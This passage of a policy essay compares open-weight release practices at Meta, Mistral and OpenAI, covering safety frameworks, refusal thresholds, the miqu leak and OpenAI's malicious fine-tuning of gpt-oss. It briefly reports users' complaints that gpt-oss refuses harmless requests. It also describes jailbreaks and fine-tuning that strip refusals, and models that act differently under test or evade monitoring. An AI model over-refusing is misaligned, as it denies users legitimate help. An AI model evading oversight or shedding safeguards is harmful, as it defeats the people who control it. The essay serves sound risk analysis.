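| Moderate (version 2: "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift. Release. | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Deploy. |
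| High | Significant uplift, without enabling a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |

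The last column shows a retreat in tone, but the rules changed less. Under version 1.1, staff already had to bring a high model down to moderate, and they could resume developing a critical model once they had found adequate mitigations. Under version 2, Meta may deploy a high or critical model only after it has defined, implemented and validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The difference is that Meta now expects to launch models that would be dangerous without safeguards. It did so with Muse Spark, a closed model that it rated high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

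Other changes make the higher levels easier to reach. "Substantially contribute" means only that a model is a material factor in an outcome. This largely addresses the complaint about "uniquely", though that word remains in one part of the critical definition. The *Meta Frontier AI Framework* post had also described the bar for cyber outcomes as "very high". Version 2 no longer requires the attacked network to have state-of-the-art protection, only the security practices typical of its kind.

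Meta also changed the "net new" criterion, which now compares what attackers could do with a model to what they could do without any general-purpose AI. This prevents one dangerous model from making the next look harmless by comparison. But in the glossary's description of an uplift study, the control group still has access to existing AI models. Such a study could find almost no uplift from a model that would add a great deal compared with having no AI at all, and Meta does not explain which comparison takes precedence.

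The most important addition for open weights is a description of the attacker. Meta wrote that attackers of a closed model can reach it only through an API, using the best available prompts and jailbreaks. Attackers of an open model can also change its behaviour through "continued training", as can attackers of a closed model if its developer sells a fine-tuning service for it.

Meta therefore committed to carrying out "domain-specific capability training" before an open release, to estimate the most a model could do. This goes beyond removing refusals because it tries to make the model better at the dangerous task itself. Meta had reported no such test for Llama 3.1. OpenAI had already run comparable tests on gpt-oss when Meta made this commitment.

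Meta's cyber thresholds are harder to meet for an open release than for an API. Meta begins with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. If the model's chance of solving a challenge within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk moderate or lower. For internal use, Meta tests the base model. For an API, it adds tools and supporting software, and for open weights it also fine-tunes the model. If a model scored 70% with tools and 80% after fine-tuning, Meta could release it immediately through an API that does not allow fine-tuning, but would have to delay an open release.

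Meta would provisionally rate that open release high risk and move on to harder tests. A model could succeed at these by, for example, taking over a realistic corporate network without setting off its standard alarms, or producing a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Meta would confirm the high rating if the model reliably succeeded at challenges of this difficulty.

The threshold is the same for open and closed releases, but an open model has to stay below it after Meta has tried to make the model more dangerous through further training. This is a stricter standard for open weights, and probably a better one than an arbitrary lower threshold, since it measures what an attacker could gain. However, Meta did not specify how much data, computing power or expertise to put into the training, so a half-hearted attempt would satisfy the wording and reveal very little.

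Meta also promised to update its published safety report promptly if it opens the weights of a model it had kept closed. Without that update, the report on the open model would still rely on tests designed for an API.

### A refusal rate for a model that can unlearn refusing

Meta can learn from capability training that a model is dangerous. It then has to find mitigations that make the model safe enough to publish, and version 2 gives much less help with this. Its illustrative criterion for biological weapons uses BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and research techniques. Meta would require the model to refuse, or otherwise answer safely, at least 80% of the time under ordinary questioning and at least 40% of the time under each attack in "a typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta may raise the threshold where the deployment increases the risk.

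A 40% refusal rate is low even for a closed model. An attacker with a good jailbreak could get answers to as many as 60% of the prompts and retry the rest. If each try had an independent 40% chance of refusal, all five of an attacker's first five tries would be refused only about 1% of the time. Real tries are not independent, since a model may refuse the same question repeatedly, but persistence would surely help. The developer of a closed model can at least ban an account that keeps trying.

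The criterion's meaning for open weights depends on whether the attack portfolio includes further training. If it does, the criterion is extremely demanding, because the model would have to give safe responses 40% of the time even after someone had trained it specifically to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues concluded that tamper resistance can at best make such training onerous. A model rated high for biology could hardly pass unless Meta had left the dangerous knowledge out of its training, so that even a fully compliant version could provide little harmful information.

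If further training is not part of the portfolio, the two percentages measure only how the model responds to people who have not trained away its refusals. That is still useful, because many would-be misusers are lazy or unskilled. But Meta's own scenarios include well-resourced groups of highly skilled people trying to produce a biological agent on a larger scale, and such a group could fine-tune a model or pay someone who can.

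The first reading fits the rest of the document better. Meta wrote that mitigations should withstand attacks that are realistic for the planned deployment, and it named continued training as one such attack for open weights. But in the passage on biological weapons, Meta never applies this rule to the 40% figure. Three weeks later, Meta described a portfolio in its report on Muse Spark, but that portfolio offers little guidance on open weights. Muse Spark was closed, so Meta reasonably filled the portfolio with prompts, such as harmful questions disguised as poems.

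One sentence elsewhere in version 2 suggests a much stricter rule. Meta wrote that once a model reaches one of the operational thresholds, mitigations "would be required throughout the model lifecycle". After people download a model's weights, Meta cannot keep a filter running on their copies, as it can on its own service. Taken literally, the requirement would therefore prevent Meta from releasing the weights of any model that needs mitigations to be safe, unless the mitigations are in the weights and no one can remove them. Meta does not draw that conclusion, and it continues to list open release among the ways it may deploy a model.

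### Loss of control

The Center for AI Policy thought it strange that version 1.1 dealt only with people misusing models, at a time when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend. Version 2 adds loss of control as a third category of risk. Meta defines this as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that could have a large effect on the world, and have no feasible way of regaining that ability.

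A developer that publishes weights deliberately gives up most of these powers over the downloaded copies. This isn't loss of control in Meta's sense, because whoever runs a copy can still turn it off. But if that person loses control of the copy, Meta cannot step in.

Meta concentrates on two failures. In the first, developers can no longer assess a model reliably before deployment, for instance because it behaves differently when it detects a test. In the second, a model evades or disables the systems that monitor it in use. Meta expects both to be about as likely with any type of deployment, including internal use. That seems reasonable for the first failure, but the second presupposes that someone is monitoring the model, and a person who downloads an open model may not do so.

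A model that copies itself onto other computers is the threat that most resembles an irreversible release. Meta mentions autonomous replication and models that steal their own weights only as emerging risks that nobody can yet measure well enough to set a threshold, though a model would not need to steal weights that are already public.

Meta's illustrative limits for this category also apply to the model as Meta trained it. A model that can complete software tasks of two hours or more should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of how readily it misbehaves as an agent. Further training could push either score past its limit. Meta promises capability training to cover what a model can do, but it describes no similar attempt to find out how much worse someone could make the model behave.

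### Who decides, and when outsiders see the evidence

The Center for AI Policy's broadest objection was that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its promises, while the company had profit and prestige to gain from releasing models. Version 2 of Meta's framework partly addresses this. Meta made its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for the decisions, and promised to protect employees who report breaches and to publish a preparedness report on each frontier release. These measures make it harder for Meta to ignore the framework quietly, but the company still chooses the tests, judges the safeguards and can rewrite the thresholds.

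Outside scrutiny might compensate for some of that, but its timing matters far more for open weights. If critics find a serious mistake in the report on a closed model, they can press Meta to take the model down, but released weights can't be recalled. Meta promised its reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which doesn't have to mean beforehand. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open after judging it under what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published results in a model card, but the full evaluation report was still to come when the weights became available, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

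## Mistral's public case for open weights

Mistral AI argues that a language model is a general-purpose tool, and that whoever builds an application with it is responsible for making that application safe. Its executives have said little about misuse and have focused on the danger of a few American companies controlling AI. Meta made a similar argument about concentrated power, but it also trained its chat models to refuse harmful requests and published a list of forbidden uses. Mistral released its first model without moderation or such a list.

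### Mistral 7B and the missing moderation

Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023, five months after its founding. In the company's own tests, the model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark with little more than half as many parameters. Mistral wrote in the launch announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), that people could use the model "without restrictions" under the Apache 2.0 licence.

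Mistral published the weights by tweeting a magnet link, which lets people download a file from one another instead of from a central server. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* pointed out that a file shared this way stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it. The company therefore lacked even the option, which most developers have, of deleting the original download.

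In the announcement, Mistral described the chat version as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism", and said it hoped to work with the community on guardrails. According to 404 Media, Mistral added that sentence only after Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, had tweeted examples of the model's answers. In response to Röttger's list of 178 questions and 404 Media's own tests, the model gave instructions for killing one's wife and for making crack cocaine, though it refused some similar questions. Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had not mentioned safety. He said the company had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to release them.

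Mistral did not immediately reply to 404 Media, but Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, answered the general criticism in early October. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to achieve safety was to create a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what not to answer. *Mistral 7B*, the model's technical paper, showed developers how to do this with a system prompt and how to use the model itself to moderate content.

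This approach is more candid about open weights than it may look. A determined attacker could also get around Llama 2's refusals, and so gained little from Mistral's decision to leave out moderation. Refusals matter more for people who would give up after one. Mensch's answer also doesn't address Röttger's complaint, since a company can leave out moderation on purpose and still measure what the model will do without it.

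### Mixtral and the models that followed

Mistral released its next model, Mixtral 8x7B, in the same way. Willison (2023) recorded in *Mixtral of experts* that the company tweeted a link to an 87-gigabyte torrent on 8 December 2023 and published a description three days later. He called the bare link a neat marketing trick. The weights were therefore already spreading before anyone outside Mistral could read what it had tested.

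Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) reported two tests of bias and sentiment but none of dangerous capabilities. The company explained that developers could use a prompt to ban some outputs, and warned that otherwise "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given". Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks, so from December 2023 state hackers like those OpenAI banned could use a model of roughly that standard, and nobody could cut off their access.

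Mistral then kept its strongest models closed for a while, starting with Mistral Large in February 2024, when it also announced a partnership with Microsoft. Bourgeot, in *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, described this as a "proprietary U-turn" by a company that had recently campaigned to relax the EU's AI Act in the name of open source. Mensch told TIME in May 2024 that nothing had changed, because Mistral had always intended to offer leading open models alongside paid ones. Mistral's founding statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), mostly supports him. In it, the company promised open releases "in parallel to developing our commercial offering", though it also said that its proprietary models would come with their weights.

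Mistral kept models closed for commercial reasons, so the closed models are not evidence that it worried about permanence. It later went back to publishing the weights of its top models, releasing Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 for research and non-commercial use and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. Between those two releases, Mensch promoted a renewed focus on open source as a way to beat richer competitors, according to *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025).

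### A tool like any other

Mensch defended open weights to TIME by comparing them to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware but which nobody has banned for that reason. At a Paris city hearing in April 2024, Mistral's public affairs director said that the company makes the engine but not the car (Ville de Paris, 2025).

The strongest version of the argument is that the company building an application knows better than the model's developer how to make it safe. The developer can't tell whether a question about poisons comes from a toxicologist, a novelist or a murderer, but a company building a tool for hospitals knows who its users are and what they need. Regulators can also inspect the finished product. If the developer sets the limits for everyone, every application inherits what Mistral called "the choices and biases of black-box model providers". Mistral also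 accepted some responsibility. Mensch said in 2023 that companies like his should supply tools for guarding a model, and thirteen months later Mistral launched one, a service that sorts text into nine categories. The announcement, *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), called system-level guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments". Mistral moderates its own chatbot, Le Chat, where it is the application maker.

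This division of labour does not account for people who download the weights and never build a product. A fraudster running Mixtral at home is also the application maker, so he is responsible for making the system safe and will ignore that duty. The police can still arrest him, as they can arrest someone who writes malware in C. But a model can supply the expertise needed to write the malware, which a programming language cannot do.

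In 2024 models supplied little of it. In May 2026 Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that Mistral's own models could find all the software vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's model Mythos (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He was partly rebuking Anthropic for what he called the marketing of fear, and partly arguing that France should control such technology itself. He did not say whether he meant models whose weights Mistral had published. If he did, anyone can now download a model that finds software flaws expertly, which helps defenders too but goes well beyond what a programming language provides.

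Mistral's second claim is that openness allows scrutiny. In its founding statement, it called open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI" because public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws and use them to detect misinformation. The release of Mistral 7B tested this idea on a small scale. An outside researcher examined the model almost immediately and publicised his findings, which was the kind of scrutiny Mistral had argued for. Mistral then added a sentence to a web page, but the same model file remained available by torrent.

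Mistral has repeatedly cited the concentration of the AI industry in its case for open weights. In 2023 it wrote of building an alternative to "the emerging AI oligopoly". Mensch told a French Senate committee in May 2024 that the natural course of events would "leave the keys to this technology to the four companies" that had captured most of tech's value over twenty years, according to French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*. Two years later he told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral had given its models to the world to decentralise the industry.

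### Giving up control as a selling point

Mistral's two launch posts of September 2023, the Mixtral post, the TIME interview and the 2026 testimony do not mention that the company cannot recall weights it has published. Its executives may find the point too obvious to mention, or may not regard it as a drawback.

Mistral has presented something close to permanence as a benefit to customers. Its CEO, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that Mistral was much more open than its rivals about deploying its technology "in places where we stop having control", and that after giving some customers the software, "we disappear from the loop". He told WIRED that countries need several sources of AI "so that nobody can turn you off". In his 2026 testimony, a month before Anthropic shut down Fable 5, he warned that essential services must not depend on AI that someone else can cut off.

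In that testimony, Mensch also spoke of permanence when discussing subjects other than open-weight releases. He described France's potential dependence on American cybersecurity models as irremediable. He also said Mistral had a dedicated safety and security team, and that this was a serious matter now that models carry out irreversible actions such as running code.

Together, these remarks suggest a better defence of permanence than Mistral has made explicitly. A developer that can withdraw a model from a terrorist can also withdraw it from a hospital or a foreign ministry, so customers who want to rule out losing access must accept that terrorists can't be cut off either. Mistral retired Mixtral 8x7B from its own service on 30 March 2025, for example, but its documentation page, *Mixtral 8x7B*, still links to the weights, so a business that depends on the model can keep it.

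However, a ministry can get the same security from a private copy, which Mistral sells by installing models on customers' own machines under contract. This protects paying customers without giving the model to others who might misuse it, but it doesn't help students or small companies that can't pay, and it assumes that the private copies won't leak.

### The January 2024 leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user named Miqu Dev uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and someone posted the link on the message board 4chan the same day. The model matched or beat Mixtral in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users guessed from its prompt format that it came from Mistral.

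Mensch confirmed this within days, writing that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had trained the old model from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely so that it would run on cheaper hardware. It also carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from using the file.

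Mensch proposed an edit, headed "Might consider attribution", to the *miqu-1-70b* model page, and the uploader accepted it. Mistral does not appear to have asked for the model's removal, and a year later the page still listed all three files.

Mistral didn't try to get the model back, so it's unclear how well a takedown would have worked, but users' reactions suggest it would have achieved little. When one person asked for the model's removal in a Hugging Face thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others answered that they would upload it again or were already sharing it by torrent. Another user had converted the files to a full-size format, which made them easier to build on. The user wolfram made a larger model, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, by stacking overlapping sections of the leaked one. It was still available in August 2026, with 28 downloads in the previous month, though its page recommends Mistral's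 newer official models instead. Interest in the leak faded because better models came out, but that would not remove the danger if the old model could already do something harmful.

Two months after the leak, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, cited it and Mixtral as evidence that powerful weights tend to spread. In its response to the US government's request for comment, *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI called the release of weights "an irreversible action" and wrote that there was likely no way to regain control of them. It accepted that the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and that open access helped safety research. But it wanted developers to publish a model's weights only if evaluators, using every feasible enhancement, could not get meaningful help from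 the model with dangerous tasks. Mistral reported no such test when it announced Mistral 7B or Mixtral.

### What Mistral has signed

Mistral, like Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish a framework explaining it by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments did not require a stricter threshold for open weights.

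That same month, TIME asked Mensch whether he could imagine noticing a capability that would make him keep a model's weights private. "Not in the foreseeable future," he said, because Mistral's models had "predictable capabilities". This is compatible with the Seoul promise if Mistral expected to stay far below any reasonable threshold, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the threshold. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, listed twelve companies with published safety policies, and Mistral was not one of them.

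The EU's binding AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some of the technical documentation required of others, though they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model adversarially, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

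Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories must write a safety framework and adopt safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. This is demanding for open weights, since attackers can train away a model's refusals. Signatories must also protect the weights from theft until they publish them. They send the framework to the EU's AI Office. They only have to publish a summary, and only if that helps to manage the risks, so Mistral could have a framework that the public has never seen.

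Mensch told TIME that the Act was "very workable" and that Mistral already met its constraints. By 2026 he was complaining to the Assemblée nationale about overlapping European rules, which occupied five of his staff with compliance. Neither comment covered the Act's most awkward provision for an open-weight developer, which lets the European Commission request that a company withdraw or recall a model. Mistral could withdraw its hosted version and the official downloads, but it could not recall the copies already on other people's machines.

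## OpenAI's reasoning for releasing gpt-oss

In 2020 OpenAI gave permanence as a reason for not publishing the weights of its language model GPT-3. In 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b while acknowledging that it could never take them back. By then OpenAI had decided that tests before release could show that a model was safe enough to publish, and competitors were publishing the weights of their own models.

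### Why OpenAI closed its models

OpenAI first faced the permanence of open-weight releases in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs and which the company feared could be used to write phishing emails. It published a small version first and larger ones in stages, watching for misuse after each. In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI said it released the full weights after observing no significant misuse. It couldn't have undone any of these releases, but each was a small step, and a bad result at one stage could have led it to withhold the next model.

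GPT-3 was much more capable, and OpenAI offered it only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models anyway, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Because it was hard to predict how people would use the technology, OpenAI thought it safer to widen access gradually than to publish a model "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

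By 2025, lost revenue and model size were weak objections to releasing a model like gpt-oss. OpenAI had stronger closed models to sell, and the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Only the objection about misuse still applied, because published weights were still just as hard to take back.

### The two conditions OpenAI set in 2024

In the NTIA comment, OpenAI defended keeping its flagship models closed by pointing out that it had been able to cut state-linked hackers off from GPT-4. It did not oppose open weights in general. It credited open models with helping academics study how AI works internally, and it had published weights for Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

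Sixteen months later, OpenAI released the weights of a model that beat GPT-4o on OpenAI's own health benchmark and came close to the newer o4-mini in coding. A banned group can run that model unobserved. The earlier comment was about models at the frontier of their day, so the release doesn't contradict it, and such a group could already download strong Chinese models. But the release does mean that the protection OpenAI described lasts only until someone publishes a model as good as the closed one.

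OpenAI said that developers planning an open release should test the model after modifying it as attackers might, and that if it turned out to pose severe risks, they might have to rely on making society more resilient. It suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the same models for defence, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and improving the detection of new pathogens. It compared this approach to responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw keep it private until defenders have had time to patch it. The comparison is optimistic, because a software company can often patch a flaw in weeks, while a public health system takes years to improve.

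OpenAI also thought that frontier capabilities would eventually spread regardless of what any single company did. On that view, withholding weights mainly delays this, and the delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare.

In its comment, OpenAI wanted assessments for catastrophic risk only from developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It thought cheaper models were much less likely to be dangerous, even with better fine-tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, put the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "the result of billions of dollars of research". Whether the comment would have exempted gpt-oss-120b therefore depends on which costs are counted. If only the training run counts, OpenAI tested a model that its own comment would have exempted.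 It was right to do so, because by 2025 a cheap training run could draw on years of expensive research.

### Altman's change of direction

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled American ones at much lower cost. On 31 January, in a Reddit question-and-answer session, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In the full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority. He did not argue that permanence had become less of a problem.

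Altman came closer to addressing permanence on 31 March 2025, when OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight model. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he promised to evaluate it under the company's Preparedness Framework, as for any closed model, and to do "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that customers wanted to fine-tune models for their own tasks and run them on their own premises, a commercial reason that Willison also recorded.

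The new policy was in tension with one of OpenAI's earlier arguments against publishing weights. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had previously cited the risk that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. By contrast, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, now wrote about what "U.S.-led democratic AI" needed to prevail. The two positions could be compatible if the United States gains more from the world building on its models than it loses by helping its rivals. But OpenAI cannot revoke a Chinese laboratory's access to gpt-oss the way it can close an API account.

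When OpenAI released the models on 5 August 2025, it made the political case for them in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It described AI models as a form of soft power and hoped that undecided countries would build on American ones. Like Zuckerberg, it cited Linux as proof of what shared development can achieve. It also cited practical benefits, such as letting governments use AI on data that cannot legally leave the country. The essay does not discuss misuse.

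In its launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI added that open models help organisations that cannot afford closed ones. It also hoped to help safety researchers. Like other reasoning models, gpt-oss writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had avoided training the model to make this text look acceptable, so that outsiders could study whether reading the chain of thought catches misbehaviour. Altman said he believed "far more good than bad" would come of the release.

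Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, also saw the release as a response to Chinese competition, and noted how much OpenAI had withheld. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said the company had deliberately used only publicly known components in the architecture so that it could release a useful model without leaking trade secrets. If he is right, OpenAI also planned for the commercial consequences of a permanent release by deciding beforehand what it was willing to make public for good.

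### What the model card leaves to others

OpenAI was blunter about permanence in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) than Zuckerberg was in his essay or Mistral was in its launch posts. It wrote that once the models are released, determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or to do harm directly, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

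OpenAI left part of the safety work to the people who deploy the models. It said some of them "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in its own products. OpenAI usually publishes a "system card" with a new model, but it called the gpt-oss document a model card because other people would build and maintain the systems that use the models. Mistral divides responsibility similarly, though OpenAI did train its models to refuse harmful requests.

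OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to put a deployer's standing instructions above whatever a user types, so that a business could set its own limits. Both models were generally worse at this than o4-mini, and OpenAI acknowledged that a deployer may therefore find it harder to block a jailbreak through those instructions than OpenAI does with its closed model. It pointed out that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. Each business has to do this for itself, however, and the same openness lets attackers remove safeguards.

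OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models for hateful content and advice on crime with their refusals in place, and the models did about as well as o4-mini. Like Meta's red teaming of Llama 2, these tests did not cover a harasser who removes the refusals. In 2020, OpenAI most wanted the power to cut off people who used its models for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. It gave up that power over gpt-oss in 2025, and its case for release was about much rarer and more severe harms. This is reasonable to defend, since society can recover from spam and plenty of other open models will write it. Still, OpenAI's 2020 objection about unpredictable misuse was broader than the dangers it tested for in 2025.

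### The case for release, premise by premise

The argument in the model card turns on "High" capability, the level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already had, in creating a known biological threat. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As released, gpt-oss-120b is below High in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement.
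2. It remains below High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity after OpenAI has fine-tuned it as a skilled attacker would.
3. Other developers' open models already come close to it on most biology tests, so publishing it would not significantly advance what open models can do.
4. Publishing it is therefore acceptable.

OpenAI checks its closed models against the same threshold, so testing gpt-oss as released was not a response to the permanence of open weights. Permanence matters when a model reaches that threshold. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology and released with safeguards. It could not have released an open model the same way.

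OpenAI had to fine-tune gpt-oss as an attacker would because anyone can alter published weights. A separate problem is that OpenAI cannot recall the weights. Its claim that the model is below High therefore has to hold for as long as anyone would want to use the model, even if someone invents a better way of drawing out its abilities. If a recall were possible, OpenAI could withdraw the model at that point.

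Permanence may not have been what first persuaded OpenAI to test this way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, praised the company for fine-tuning gpt-oss and consulting outsiders. But he said OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its frontier models, failed to do it, and then quietly removed the promise. If he is right, the open release led OpenAI to do testing it had already promised for its closed models too.

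The comparison with other open models is the part of OpenAI's reasoning that permanence influenced most. In the technical paper on the tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explained that "the lack of meaningful post-release interventions" had led OpenAI to give differential harm more weight than in earlier releases. By this they meant how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with existing technology. They didn't explain the connection, but it is probably that attackers keep whatever advantage an open model gives them, so a small addition matters more, even from a model well below High.

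Used this way, the comparison makes release harder, because a model has to pass it as well as stay below High. But it gets easier to pass whenever someone else publishes a stronger model, and this happened while OpenAI was testing. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with a version of DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, a non-profit OpenAI had brought in as an outside assessor, found that the adversarially tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Then the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that these were competitive with the tuned gpt-oss.

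Wallace and colleagues were a little more cautious than the model card, writing that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. They also warned that if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models could gradually reach High. They wrote that developers should therefore consider absolute risk (the total risk a model poses) as well as the risk it adds. In OpenAI's argument, the High threshold serves as the check on absolute risk.

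Readers can follow OpenAI's argument, but they have to take its word for what "below High" means, because they cannot see exactly where the threshold is. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of OpenAI's fine-tuning methods, asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR counted the request as only partially addressed. METR's review did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. If the threshold is badly placed, OpenAI cannot correct the mistake after releasing the weights, although it could with a closed model.

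OpenAI's argument also depends on a rule that a model may be released if it stays below the High threshold even in an attacker's hands and adds little to what is already available. OpenAI never quite committed to such a rule. It wrote that the findings "informed our decision", which leaves open what it would have done with worse results. Mowshowitz thought these two conditions together were the right rule, "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing".

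OpenAI's 2024 condition about resilience applied only to models that posed severe risks, so gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged to be below High, did not have to meet it. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need weights that resist harmful fine-tuning, and a society better protected against biological and cyber attacks. Those protections have to be in place before such a model is released. At launch, OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss, but their findings, like outside scrutiny of Meta's models, came too late to affect the release.

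### Unwise, or too restricted

Mowshowitz approved of the tests but still called the release "a huge mistake". His main worry was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The chains of thought in gpt-oss are unfiltered, and he expected Chinese companies to train on them, build directly on the weights, and work out much of how OpenAI trains its models. This prediction depended on the models being good enough to copy, which he wasn't sure of. OpenAI's premises concern what an attacker can do with gpt-oss, so they don't cover what a competitor can learn from it, although losing that knowledge to competitors would be just as permanent.

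He also suspected that OpenAI had understated how much gpt-oss advanced the frontier of open models. Its improvement over other open models on one of the biology tests looked substantial to him, and it is far smaller and cheaper to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. He worried that developers would keep publishing models that were better than existing ones, but not by enough to count as advancing the frontier.

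In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tentatively supported the release. He thought it would reduce deaths in the longer term and expected it to help safety research. But he also estimated that it would cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism, which made him reluctant to endorse it strongly. That figure is an expected value, so it could reflect a small chance of a very large attack.

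Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect count as High in biology, and a 35% chance for o3, a stronger closed model. The o3 estimate matters because Wallace and colleagues treated o3 as known to be below High and showed that the tuned gpt-oss mostly scored lower. If OpenAI misjudged o3, that result is much less reassuring. These estimates are one person's guesses. A commenter replied that gpt-oss posed "next to zero risk" because it had been trained to do well on benchmarks and made too many things up to be useful. Greenblatt accepted that it might be much less capable than it appeared.

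Many users complained instead that OpenAI had made the models too cautious. One user quoted by Mowshowitz could not get gpt-oss to confirm that he was typing the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise", and another thought it contained little besides safety training and skill at science benchmarks. Mowshowitz had some sympathy with OpenAI, since a model that anyone can attack for as long as they like needs stronger safeguards to begin with. But those safeguards mostly inconvenience people who leave them in place. The Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since the release, and these are available to anyone, including people planning attacks.

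## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI expected people to strip the safeguards from gpt-oss, so before publishing the weights, it stripped them itself and tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. It calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, wanted to know the most harm a capable attacker could do with the model in biology and hacking. They published the design and results on launch day.

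Other developers had mostly measured how often their open models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cited the papers on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples.

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, but the figures in OpenAI's model card come from the released version. Their paper and the model card disagree in several places, and the difference in versions probably explains some of the disagreements.

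### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

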